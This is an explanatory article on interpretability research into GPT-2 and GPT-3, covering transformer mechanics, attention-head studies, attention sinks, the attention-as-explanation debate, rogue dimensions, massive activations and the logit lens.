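# What interpretability research established about the internal workings of GPT-2 and GPT-3

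## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the parts of a transformer

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models that OpenAI introduced in 2019 and 2020. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To write, it picks one piece, appends it and repeats. Both models are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language technology since 2017. Training adjusts a transformer's parameters, also called weights, until its predictions fit a large body of text. Nobody designs the resulting procedure, so interpretability researchers try to work out from the trained network how it completes a sentence.

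For language models, much of that work was first called BERTology. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018, and the word came to cover the study of what other trained transformers, including GPT-2, have learned and how their parts work. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT alone. One fairly settled result was that, across different tasks and methods, researchers could recover information about syntax most easily from BERT's middle layers (roughly layers 6 to 9 in the 12-layer version, in one study of syntactic trees). Another was that some attention heads, the units that move information between words, are redundant. One group cut most of BERT's layers down to a single head. Switching heads off sometimes improved performance, and *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports absolute gains of up to 3.2%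 from doing so.

The survey also reported that BERT's internal vectors contained a good deal of grammatical information, yet its predictions handled negation badly and stayed the same when an experimenter shuffled the words or deleted subjects and objects. Rogers and colleagues thought the more likely explanation was that BERT had syntactic knowledge it did not need for its tasks. If so, finding information inside a model is weak evidence about what the model does with it, and this applies equally to GPT-2.

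BERT is trained to fill in hidden words in a passage using the context on both sides. A GPT model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) at each position, using only the current token and the earlier ones. The vector at the end of a sentence must therefore contain whatever the model needs to predict the token that follows.

### Four open models and a closed one

GPT-2 came in four sizes. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), which introduced GPT-2, gives the number of layers and the width of each size. Width is the length of the vector that the model keeps for each token. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) adds the number of heads per layer. The figures for GPT-3 come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

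| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 | 124 million |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 | 355 million |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 20 | 720 | 1,280 | 774 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 1,600 | about 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 (largest) | 96 | 96 | 9,216 | 12,288 | 175 billion |

Older studies often call the two smallest models "117M" and "345M" because OpenAI originally published parameter counts that it later said were wrong. XL has 1,558 million parameters, which some papers round to 1.6 billion.

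OpenAI did not publish the four together. It released the small model in February 2019, the medium one in May and the large one in August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the last release to 5 November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain the delay by the fear that people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. The same report lists the scientific analysis of a model's activations among the uses OpenAI had in mind. (An activation is any intermediate number that the network computes on the way to its output.)

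OpenAI published GPT-2's weights as well as its code, which mattered for interpretability because anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machine, record every activation, change one of them and rerun the rest of the computation. GPT-2 small is also convenient because it takes up only about half a gigabyte at four bytes per parameter, so it can run on a laptop, and its 144 attention heads are few enough to examine one at a time. Once a few groups had mapped parts of it, others had a further reason to choose the same model, because they could check their own methods against those results.

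Researchers outside OpenAI couldn't study GPT-3 this way, because OpenAI kept the weights and sold access through a programming interface that returned text and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) calls GPT-2 and GPT-3 "functionally similar", and Brown and colleagues used GPT-2's architecture for GPT-3, except that alternating layers restrict attention to a band of nearby positions. But GPT-3 has 64 times as many heads as GPT-2 small, was trained on 570 gigabytes of text rather than 40, and proved much better at picking up a new task from examples in its prompt. The similarities make it reasonable to guess, but do not show, that GPT-3 has parts like those found in GPT-2.

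Researchers who wanted a model larger than GPT-2 used open substitutes for GPT-3 from EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective. Its GPT-Neo models go up to 2.7 billion parameters (32 layers with 20 attention heads each), and GPT-J has 6 billion (28 layers with 16 heads each, width 4,096). Several well-known experiments on "GPT-style" models used GPT-J, which is about a thirtieth of GPT-3's size.

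### One sentence through GPT-2 small

A competent writer continues the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. To predict "are", a left-to-right model has to move information from the second word to the fifth.

The tokeniser first cuts the text into five tokens, some of which include a leading space: "The", " keys", " to", " the" and " cabinet". GPT-2's tokeniser starts from the 256 possible bytes and merges frequent sequences into longer ones, up to a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words get their own token, while rarer ones are split into several.

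Each token then becomes a vector. The embedding matrix, $W_E$, has one row of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 takes the five rows it needs and adds to each a second vector that encodes the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every later part of the network takes its input from this stream and adds its output back to it. Nothing overwrites the stream, so whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless another component adds the opposite.

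GPT-2 small updates the five streams in twelve layers. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Before each block comes a layer norm, which rescales the vector to a standard size:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's 768 entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The formulas below follow *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). They leave out small constant terms (biases), and $x_i$ is the normalised vector at position $i$, written as a row.

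An attention block contains twelve heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices of 768 by 64, to give a query $x_iW_Q$, a key $x_jW_K$ and a value $x_jW_V$. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j}\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right),\qquad j \le i$$

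The output of the head is the weighted sum of the values, which a fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts back to 768 numbers:

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O$$

Suppose that one head, at the position of " cabinet", gives a weight of 0.8 to " keys" and spreads the rest over the other tokens. The head then adds to the stream at " cabinet" a vector that comes mostly from " keys", and if $W_V$ and $W_O$ preserve the part of that vector that marks a plural, the fifth position now holds the information it needs. (The numbers are invented; whether GPT-2 small has such a head is the sort of thing researchers set out to discover.)

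Elhage and colleagues observed that the four matrices only ever act in pairs, so that two products describe the whole head:

$$W_{QK} = W_QW_K^\top \qquad\qquad W_{OV} = W_VW_O$$

The QK matrix determines where the head attends, since the score between two positions is just $x_iW_{QK}x_j^\top$ before scaling. The OV matrix determines what the head copies from a position once it attends there. The two are separate. A head could attend to the previous token and copy its identity, or attend to the same token and copy only its grammatical number, and a picture of the attention weights would look identical in both cases. (Papers that write vectors as columns reverse the order of the products.)

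These products made it possible to analyze a head from its weights alone. Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. With no layers, the model is the embedding followed by the output matrix, and the best it can learn is which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". One attention layer adds patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A changes the odds of C after B. Multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the output matrix on the other gives a table of how much attending to each token raises or lowers the odds of every possible next token. With two layers, a later head can use information that an earlier one moved, and the team found induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. GPT-2 is harder to analyze this way because heads after its first attention block no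 longer receive bare token embeddings, which makes such a table at best an approximation. It also has feed-forward blocks in every layer, and Elhage and colleagues said they had had much less success with those.

A feed-forward block acts on each position separately. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}} = \sum_{u=1}^{3072} n_u\,w^{\mathrm{out}}_u,\qquad n_u = g(x\cdot w^{\mathrm{in}}_u)$$

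Each neuron $u$ compares the incoming vector with its own input weights $w^{\mathrm{in}}_u$. The function $g$, a smooth curve called GELU, passes large positive matches almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. The result is the neuron's activation, $n_u$, and the neuron adds its output weights, multiplied by $n_u$, to the stream. Because $g$ acts on each neuron individually, there is some reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful. There is no such reason for the 768 coordinates of the stream, because one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same model. Research has only partly confirmed the expectation about neurons. One possible cause is that GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, which share a stream of 768 dimensions with the heads.

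After the twelfth layer, a final layer norm rescales the stream at " cabinet", and the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts it into 50,257 scores called logits, one per vocabulary token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In GPT-2, $W_U$ is the transpose of the embedding matrix. The logit difference in the example is the score of " are" minus the score of " is". If it is positive, GPT-2 gives the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one.

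Since every component only ever adds to the stream, the logits split into a sum:

$$\mathrm{logits} = \Big(x^0 + \sum_{144\ \mathrm{heads}}\mathrm{head} + \sum_{12\ \mathrm{layers}}\mathrm{FFN}\Big)W_U$$

Here $x^0$ is the starting vector, and the equation holds if one treats the scaling in the last layer norm as fixed. The preference for " are" over " is" then splits into 157 numbers, one for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the starting vector. These numbers measure only direct contributions, so a head in layer 3 that supplies a crucial input to a head in layer 9 may score close to zero.

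### Kinds of evidence

One could start studying how GPT-2 handles the cabinet sentence by changing the prompt, which doesn't require looking inside the model. If the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and the reverse after "The key to the cabinets", then it isn't simply matching the verb to the nearest noun. These tests work on both GPT-2 and GPT-3, and they are the only direct way to establish what a model does. They reveal little about how the model does it, because many different internal procedures would give the same answers.

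A researcher who has a model's weights can record what its components do, such as which tokens a head attends to or which texts activate a neuron. These records help researchers form hypotheses with little effort, but they can mislead. Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large attention weight on a tiny vector has almost no effect.

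Decoding tests what information an activation contains. For example, one could train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the stream at " cabinet" whether the subject was plural. If the probe succeeds, the activation contains that information in some form, although a powerful enough probe may compute part of the answer itself. And as Tenney and colleagues wrote, in a line Rogers and colleagues quote, "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used."

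To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change something inside the network, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the outputs. The simplest such intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The researcher measures the logit difference on a sentence, then measures it again with the output of one head set to zero or to its average over many other texts. The average is often safer because later layers may never have received a zero from that head in training, so the unfamiliar input could cause the damage rather than the missing information. If the logit difference falls sharply, the head mattered for this sentence, though the experiment doesn't show what the head computed. A small drop is harder to interpret because the head may be irrelevant, or other heads may supply the same information, as studies that pruned most of BERT's heads with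 little loss in performance suggest.

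## Watching where attention goes

Attention weights are the easiest part of GPT-2 to inspect, because the model computes them on every run and each head's weights form a table of which token attends to which. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) studied these tables for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

They began with pictures. Vig had written BertViz, a tool that draws attention as lines between words, and he described it separately in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019). Its attention-head view shows one or more heads of a single layer. The model view shows a thumbnail of every head at once, which makes a few shapes easy to spot: several heads in layer 0 attend to the current token, for example, and others attend to the first token of the text. The neuron view multiplies a head's query and key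 one coordinate at a time, so a user can see which coordinates produce a high score. (These "neurons" are the 64 coordinates of a query or key, and have nothing to do with the neurons of the feed-forward blocks.)

### Attention and grammar over 10,000 sentences

A head may behave differently from one sentence to the next, so Vig and Belinkov also measured attention across many sentences. They sampled 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, which OpenAI had left out of GPT-2's training data, and used 10,000 of them for the measurements. They labelled parts of speech and dependency relations with spaCy, a language-processing program. A dependency relation links a word to the one it grammatically depends on, such as a subject to its verb.

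Three of their measures are averages over pairs of tokens, weighted by attention:

$$\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}(x)\,f(i,j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $x$ runs over the sentences and $a_{ij}(x)$ is the head's attention from token $i$ to token $j$. For the part-of-speech share, $f$ is 1 if token $j$ has a given tag and 0 otherwise. For dependency alignment, $f$ is 1 if a dependency relation links the two tokens, in either direction. For attention distance, $f$ is $i-j$, the number of tokens the head reaches back. The fourth measure, variability, uses the average weight $\bar a_{ij}$ between two positions over all sentences:

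$$\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i} |a_{ij}(x)-\bar a_{ij}|}{2\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}(x)}$$

A head that attends by position alone has the same weights in every sentence and scores near 0. A higher score means the head's attention depends on the words.

Many heads favoured a particular part of speech. Head 9.0 gave 43% of its attention to nouns, against a mean of 21% over all heads, and for 13 of the 16 part-of-speech tags, at least one head gave more than double the mean share. The five heads that most favoured determiners (words such as "the") were all in the first four layers, while the five that most favoured proper nouns were all in the last three, possibly because recognising a name takes more context. Attention reached furthest back in the deepest layers, although heads within one layer differed widely. Head 5.1 reached furthest, going back 14.2 tokens on average in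 sentences that averaged 27.7 tokens. It concentrates on words in repeated phrases, which can be far apart.

Vig and Belinkov reported that attention follows dependency relations most closely in the middle layers, as probing studies had also suggested. The peak is in layers 2 to 4, where attention also spans the shortest distance. Grammatically related words tend to be close together. In the study's corpus, two adjacent tokens had a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation, compared with 7% for tokens five apart and 2% for tokens ten apart. A head can therefore score well on dependency alignment just by attending to nearby tokens. Across all heads, the correlation between alignment and distance was −0.73.

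Head 4.11 is the clearest case. It has the highest dependency alignment of all 144 heads, 0.42, and the lowest variability, 0.004. It attends to the previous token almost regardless of what that token is, and its alignment score is simply the 42% chance that neighbours are related. The score reflects English word order, and gives no reason to think that the head responds to grammar. (Heads like this one turned out to matter for another reason, as a part of the induction mechanism.)

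The measure can also miss useful attention. In "The keys to the cabinet", attention from " cabinet" back to " keys" would help GPT-2 predict "are". But the two words have no direct dependency relation, since "cabinet" depends on "to" and "to" depends on "keys". A head that attended this way would get no credit for it, while a previous-token head would get credit for linking " to" with " keys" and " cabinet" with " the".

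Some heads in GPT-2 small do seem to attend to words that help predict the next token. For each head, Vig and Belinkov read the sentences that produced the largest single attention weights. Head 11.10 attended from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun, which helps predict the verb that comes next. In a sentence about the prospects of assistance in another war with Germany, for example, it attended from "Germany" back to "prospects". Head 10.10 attended from a half-finished acronym to the part of the full name that supplies its next letters, and head 11.2 attended from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia". However, this method selects the sentences on which a head behaves most distinctively, and most heads showed several kinds of pattern. Attention maps also don't show what head 11.10 copies from the noun.

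### The first token

All of these figures, including the part-of-speech shares and alignment scores, exclude attention to the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of GPT-2's attention on average and more than 97% in some heads. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and discarded it as uninformative, because heads appeared to attend to the first token by default when no other token was relevant.

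The same pattern later caused a practical problem in other models. To save memory on long texts, engineers tried keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that models broke down as soon as the first tokens were dropped. With only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book in memory, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among) of 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

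Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. They attribute them to the softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place because every later position can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token is also the only one that attention never updates with information from other tokens, since it has no earlier tokens to attend to.

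A head that attends to the sink does almost nothing only if the vector it copies from there is small. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured this in a replica of GPT-2 medium, using texts that start with a fixed beginning-of-sequence token. For the median head, the output from that token was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so the head is mostly off when most of its attention is on that token. For example, if it places 90% of its attention there and 10% on " keys", it adds about a tenth of what it would add if it attended only to " keys", plus a constant vector about half that size.

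Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that operate this switch. Since a head takes its input from the stream that earlier neurons add to, one can estimate from the weights alone how much a neuron $u$ raises a head's attention to the first token:

$$h_u = \hat w^{\mathrm{out}}_u\, W_Q\, k_{\mathrm{first}}^\top$$

Here $\hat w^{\mathrm{out}}_u$ is the neuron's output weight vector scaled to length one, and $k_{\mathrm{first}}$ is the head's key for the first token. A large positive value suggests that the neuron switches the head off, and a large negative value that it switches the head on. The team then tested neuron 3594 in layer 4, which scored highest in that layer for head 5.0. They removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input only. Where the neuron had been active, attention to the first token fell and the head's output grew, as expected from the neuron's score. They show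 five more examples but don't say how many heads GPT-2 controls in this way.

### How GPT-2 makes a sink, and why

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small to particular weights. Their account depends on one of the bias terms that the formulas earlier left out. A query is really $x_iW_Q + b_Q$, where $b_Q$ is a learned constant, so every attention score contains the term

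$$b_Q\,(x_jW_K)^\top$$

This term depends on the target $j$ but not on the attending position $i$. If it is large for some token, all later tokens attend to that token more. In GPT-2 small it is far larger for the first position than for any other. The feed-forward block in the first layer turns the first position's encoding into a vector with extreme values in three of its 768 coordinates (138, 378 and 447). In most heads, the key weights line up those three coordinates with $b_Q$.

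To test this, the team changed one ingredient at a time on 300 passages of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They recorded the average attention that tokens in the second half of a passage gave to the first position:

| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Zero the first token's embedding | 0.561 |
| Give the first position the second position's encoding | 0.017 |
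| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The baseline resembles Vig and Belinkov's 57% partly by coincidence, because it covers different texts and only eight of the twelve layers. The first token's identity doesn't matter, and its position accounts for nearly all of the sink. Swapping the processed position signal between the first two positions reduced the figure to 0.035, while swapping the raw encodings at the same point left it at 0.557. The heads evidently depend on the position signal after the feed-forward block has processed it. This explanation is incomplete, since almost half of the sink remains without any query biases.

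It also doesn't generalise. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models that lack query biases, feed-forward blocks or position encodings still have sinks. Training seems to produce sinks through whatever mechanism the architecture allows, which suggests that they are useful for something.

One proposal is that attention sinks limit how much information mixes across positions. Each attention layer averages information across positions, and after many layers the positions can become hard to tell apart. A head that attends to a small, fixed vector adds little to this averaging. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) predicted from this that sinks should grow with model size and with the length of training texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave at least 80% of their attention to the first token, compared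 with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Small models that they trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts had many.

Their more direct test is harder to interpret. They changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B ("greatest" to "best") and found that the effect spread much further through the network when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. But in their own small models, removing a start token that had always come first in training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so some of the extra spread in Gemma may come from general damage to the model.

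A head in Gemma's first layer illustrates the use of such a default. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, which has the smallest value vector. Barbero and colleagues compare this behavior to an if-else statement.

If attention sinks mainly serve to switch heads off, a model with another way to do this should not develop them. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-style models with learned gates that scale attention outputs up or down depending on the current hidden state. Separate gates for each head eliminated the sinks with little effect on perplexity. A single gate shared by all heads at a token did not eliminate them, which is consistent with sinks serving to switch heads off individually. Sinks are therefore not necessary, although Barbero and colleagues describe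 their formation as seemingly inevitable. Some changes to the normalisation removed most of the very large activations that usually accompany sinks but left the sinks in place, so the two can be separated.

Two findings fit less well. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink in Mamba, a type of model without softmax attention, although earlier work had reported little or no sink in some architectures. If that result holds, softmax can't be the only cause of the sink. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites an analysis claiming that the sink encodes global information that affects the output. In GPT-2, the first position can't summarise the text that follows because it receives none of it, but a constant vector could still act as a learned adjustment to a head's output.

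### Does attention explain a prediction?

In 2019, researchers were arguing about whether a large attention weight means that a word mattered. Most of the evidence came from text classifiers built on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence. These classifiers had a single attention layer just before the output, and people often presented its weights as the reason for a prediction.

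Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the output changes when the word is removed, and how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's vector. The weights often didn't correlate with either. They also shuffled the attention weights of trained models and, in a separate test, searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights, and argued that the original weights can't be the explanation if very different ones give the same answer. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered weights in trained classifiers and concluded, more mildly, that attention predicts importance noisily and is not a "fail-safe indicator".

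Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. It chose weights separately for each text and ignored the parts of the model that compute them, so it didn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. They also thought that attention could be one valid explanation among several. On some of the datasets, attention made little difference, so it is unsurprising that other weights worked as well. On news topics, for example, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960.

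Their positive evidence came from a simpler network that processes each word separately, then combines the words using weights that can be supplied from outside. When detecting diabetes from hospital notes, it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's attention weights. Weights from a model trained to attend differently gave only 0.503. The LSTM's weights therefore contained information about which words matter. On a similar task for anaemia, however, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931).

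Neither side's results apply directly to GPT-2, where later heads receive vectors that earlier layers have already changed, so attention to the position of " keys" isn't simply attention to that word. The sink makes the weights even harder to interpret, since the largest weight in a head often goes to the token that contributes least. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists fixes that researchers proposed after the dispute, including multiplying each weight by the size of the vector it applies to, which would correct for the sink. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should try to make attention work as an explanation when other measures of a word's importance already existed.

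Pruning avoids having to interpret weights by removing whole heads. Vig and Belinkov cite two 2019 pruning studies, one by Michel, Levy and Neubig and one by Voita and colleagues, for the finding that single heads may have little effect on overall performance. They connect this to the heads that put nearly all their attention on the first token. The small output of such heads would explain why a model can do without them on most text. But pruning studies usually judge a head by its effect on average performance. Removing a head like Gemma's apostrophe head could barely change the average but still make the model worse on every sentence that needs it.

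The general dispute was never clearly settled. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still treats it as open, notes that both sides argued mainly from experiments, and cites work according to which the answer depends heavily on the task. In practice, researchers can use GPT-2's attention maps to identify possible places to intervene. In 2026, Ran-Milo and colleagues used maps to show how each change they made to the model affected the sink.

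## Measuring and decoding the hidden states

Attention weights show which positions a head reads from, but not the contents of the 768-number vector at each position. Researchers have studied these vectors, the hidden states of the residual stream, mainly by measuring the angles between them or converting them into words.

### How similar are GPT-2's vectors?

Older methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe give every word one fixed vector. Researchers usually compare two such vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

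$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\sum_{i}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In GPT-2, a word gets a different vector in every sentence, and Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how different. He compared GPT-2 small with BERT and ELMo (an LSTM-based model), using sentences in which the same words recur. For example, "dog" occurs in one sentence about a panda dog on a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back. If a word occurs $n$ times and $h^j_\ell$ is its vector after layer $\ell$ at the $j$-th occurrence, its self-similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of occurrences:

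$$\mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w)=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos\big(h^j_\ell,\,h^k_\ell\big)$$

A second measure is the average cosine similarity between each word's vector in a sentence and the mean of the sentence's word vectors. A third is the share of the variance in a word's vectors across contexts that a single direction can explain, which is an upper limit on how well one fixed vector could replace them.

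A self-similarity of 0.95 seems high, but it means little if two unrelated words have a cosine of 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline, the average cosine between randomly chosen words. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, this baseline would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose steeply, until in the last layer any two words had an almost perfect cosine similarity on average. Vectors that crowd into a narrow cone like this are called anisotropic. (Here layer 0 is the embedding, so layer 12 is the output of GPT-2 small's last layer.)

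With the baseline subtracted, GPT-2's vectors depended on context more than those of BERT and ELMo. In its last layer, the vectors for two occurrences of the same word were hardly more alike than those for two random words. Vectors for words such as "the" and "of" varied more than most, although these words have few meanings, so GPT-2 doesn't seem to represent each word with one of a few fixed senses. Vectors for words in the same sentence were no more alike than those for random words in GPT-2, but were clearly more alike in BERT and ELMo.

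The third measure was below 5% after the same kind of adjustment. Before the adjustment, it was about 30% in most layers of GPT-2, but a single direction explained nearly as much of the variance among random words. Taken at face value, these results suggest that GPT-2 gradually loses information about which word it is processing.

### Three coordinates out of 768

The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated how much each coordinate contributed to it for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine was 0.885. One coordinate accounted for 76.3% of that, and the next two for 13.1% and 7.8%. The other 765 coordinates contributed less than 3% in total. When they removed the five coordinates that contributed most, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer.

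A single large coordinate can give two mostly unrelated vectors a high cosine similarity. Suppose two vectors have unrelated values of magnitude about 1 in 767 coordinates, and both have the value 100 in the last one. The products of the unrelated values roughly cancel in the dot product, leaving about 100 × 100 = 10,000. Each vector has a squared length of about 10,767, so the cosine is about 0.93, even though 767 of the 768 coordinates are unrelated.

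In GPT-2's last layer, the outliers raise the cosines and also change which pairs of tokens look most alike. A large value that was the same for every token would raise all cosines without changing their ranking. When Timkey and van Schijndel recomputed the cosines with the top three coordinates removed, the new values explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. The raw cosine between two last-layer vectors therefore mostly reflects those three coordinates.

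The "rogue dimensions" that dominate the cosine similarity between GPT-2's hidden states have much less influence on its predictions. Researchers set individual dimensions to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. In the final layer, removing the rogue dimensions made almost no difference. Across the models they tested, the values in these dimensions depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text.

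Outliers may matter more elsewhere in the network. Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) found unusually large weights in GPT-2's layer norms, and performance collapsed when they set those weights to zero. Layer norm may also explain why the outliers line up with single coordinates. Its learned scale acts on each coordinate separately, which gives individual coordinates a role they would not otherwise have.

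A simple correction is to standardise each coordinate, using its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over many tokens:

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

After standardisation, no coordinate can dominate because of its scale. To test whether this helped, Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over at least 200 sentences and compared the cosines between these averages with people's similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. The raw vectors agreed poorly with the ratings in GPT-2's last layer. Once the vectors were standardised, the models' later layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough to fix the poor agreement in GPT-2's last layer, because the outlier coordinates there also vary widely from token to token.

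Removing five coordinates changes what Ethayarajh's measurements imply. Without them, occurrences of the same word were much more alike than random words in every layer. GPT-2 evidently retains a good deal of information about the current word through the final layer, but a few coordinates had obscured this in the cosine similarities.

### Very large activations

A few individual values in the residual stream are also enormous. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median in its hidden state. In one LLaMA2-7B example, at most four of about 40,000 values qualified. The largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token, where the attention sink forms.

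Rogue dimensions and massive activations overlap but are distinct. In 128-token texts like those Timkey and van Schijndel used, fewer than 2% of random pairs include a first token, so huge values at first tokens can't produce an average cosine of 0.885. The coordinates responsible must be large at ordinary tokens too. Sun and colleagues found a similar separation in two LLaMA2 models, where none of the coordinates that were large at many tokens contained a massive activation.

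A massive activation has its effect through layer norm. If one of 768 coordinates is 3,000 and the rest are around 1, the standard deviation is about 108, so dividing by it shrinks the ordinary values to about 0.01. The next block then receives nearly the same vector whatever the word was, and later heads can use the position as a constant, much like a bias term.

Sun and colleagues tested this in LLaMA2-13B, which has only two massive activations in any text. Setting both to zero in the layer where they first appear raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity at 4.88, so the model relies on these activations but doesn't need them to carry information about the text.

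The team also trained three small GPT-2 models from scratch. One was standard, one had a learned start token, and one gave each head an extra learned key and value to attend to. All three predicted text equally well, but only the third had no massive activations. GPT-2 seems to develop them because its heads need a constant to attend to and the architecture doesn't supply one. Massive activations still appeared when the extra key and value were fixed at zero, or when a learned constant was added to each head's output instead.

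Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that massive activations in the language models they studied come from one feed-forward block, as they do in GPT-2 small. The block produces them when a single coordinate of its input passes a threshold. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), the massive activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceed the largest number that a common 16-bit format can store, so they become infinities in that format.

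### The logit lens

A cosine can show that two vectors are alike, but not what either of them represents. In August 2020, a pseudonymous blogger proposed a way to read single vectors (nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*). GPT-2 converts the last vector at each position into token scores, and one can apply the same conversion to the vectors from earlier layers. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to it, the final scores are

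$$\mathrm{logits}=\mathrm{LN}\Big(h_\ell+\sum_{k>\ell}F_k\Big)W_U$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

It shows what GPT-2 would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

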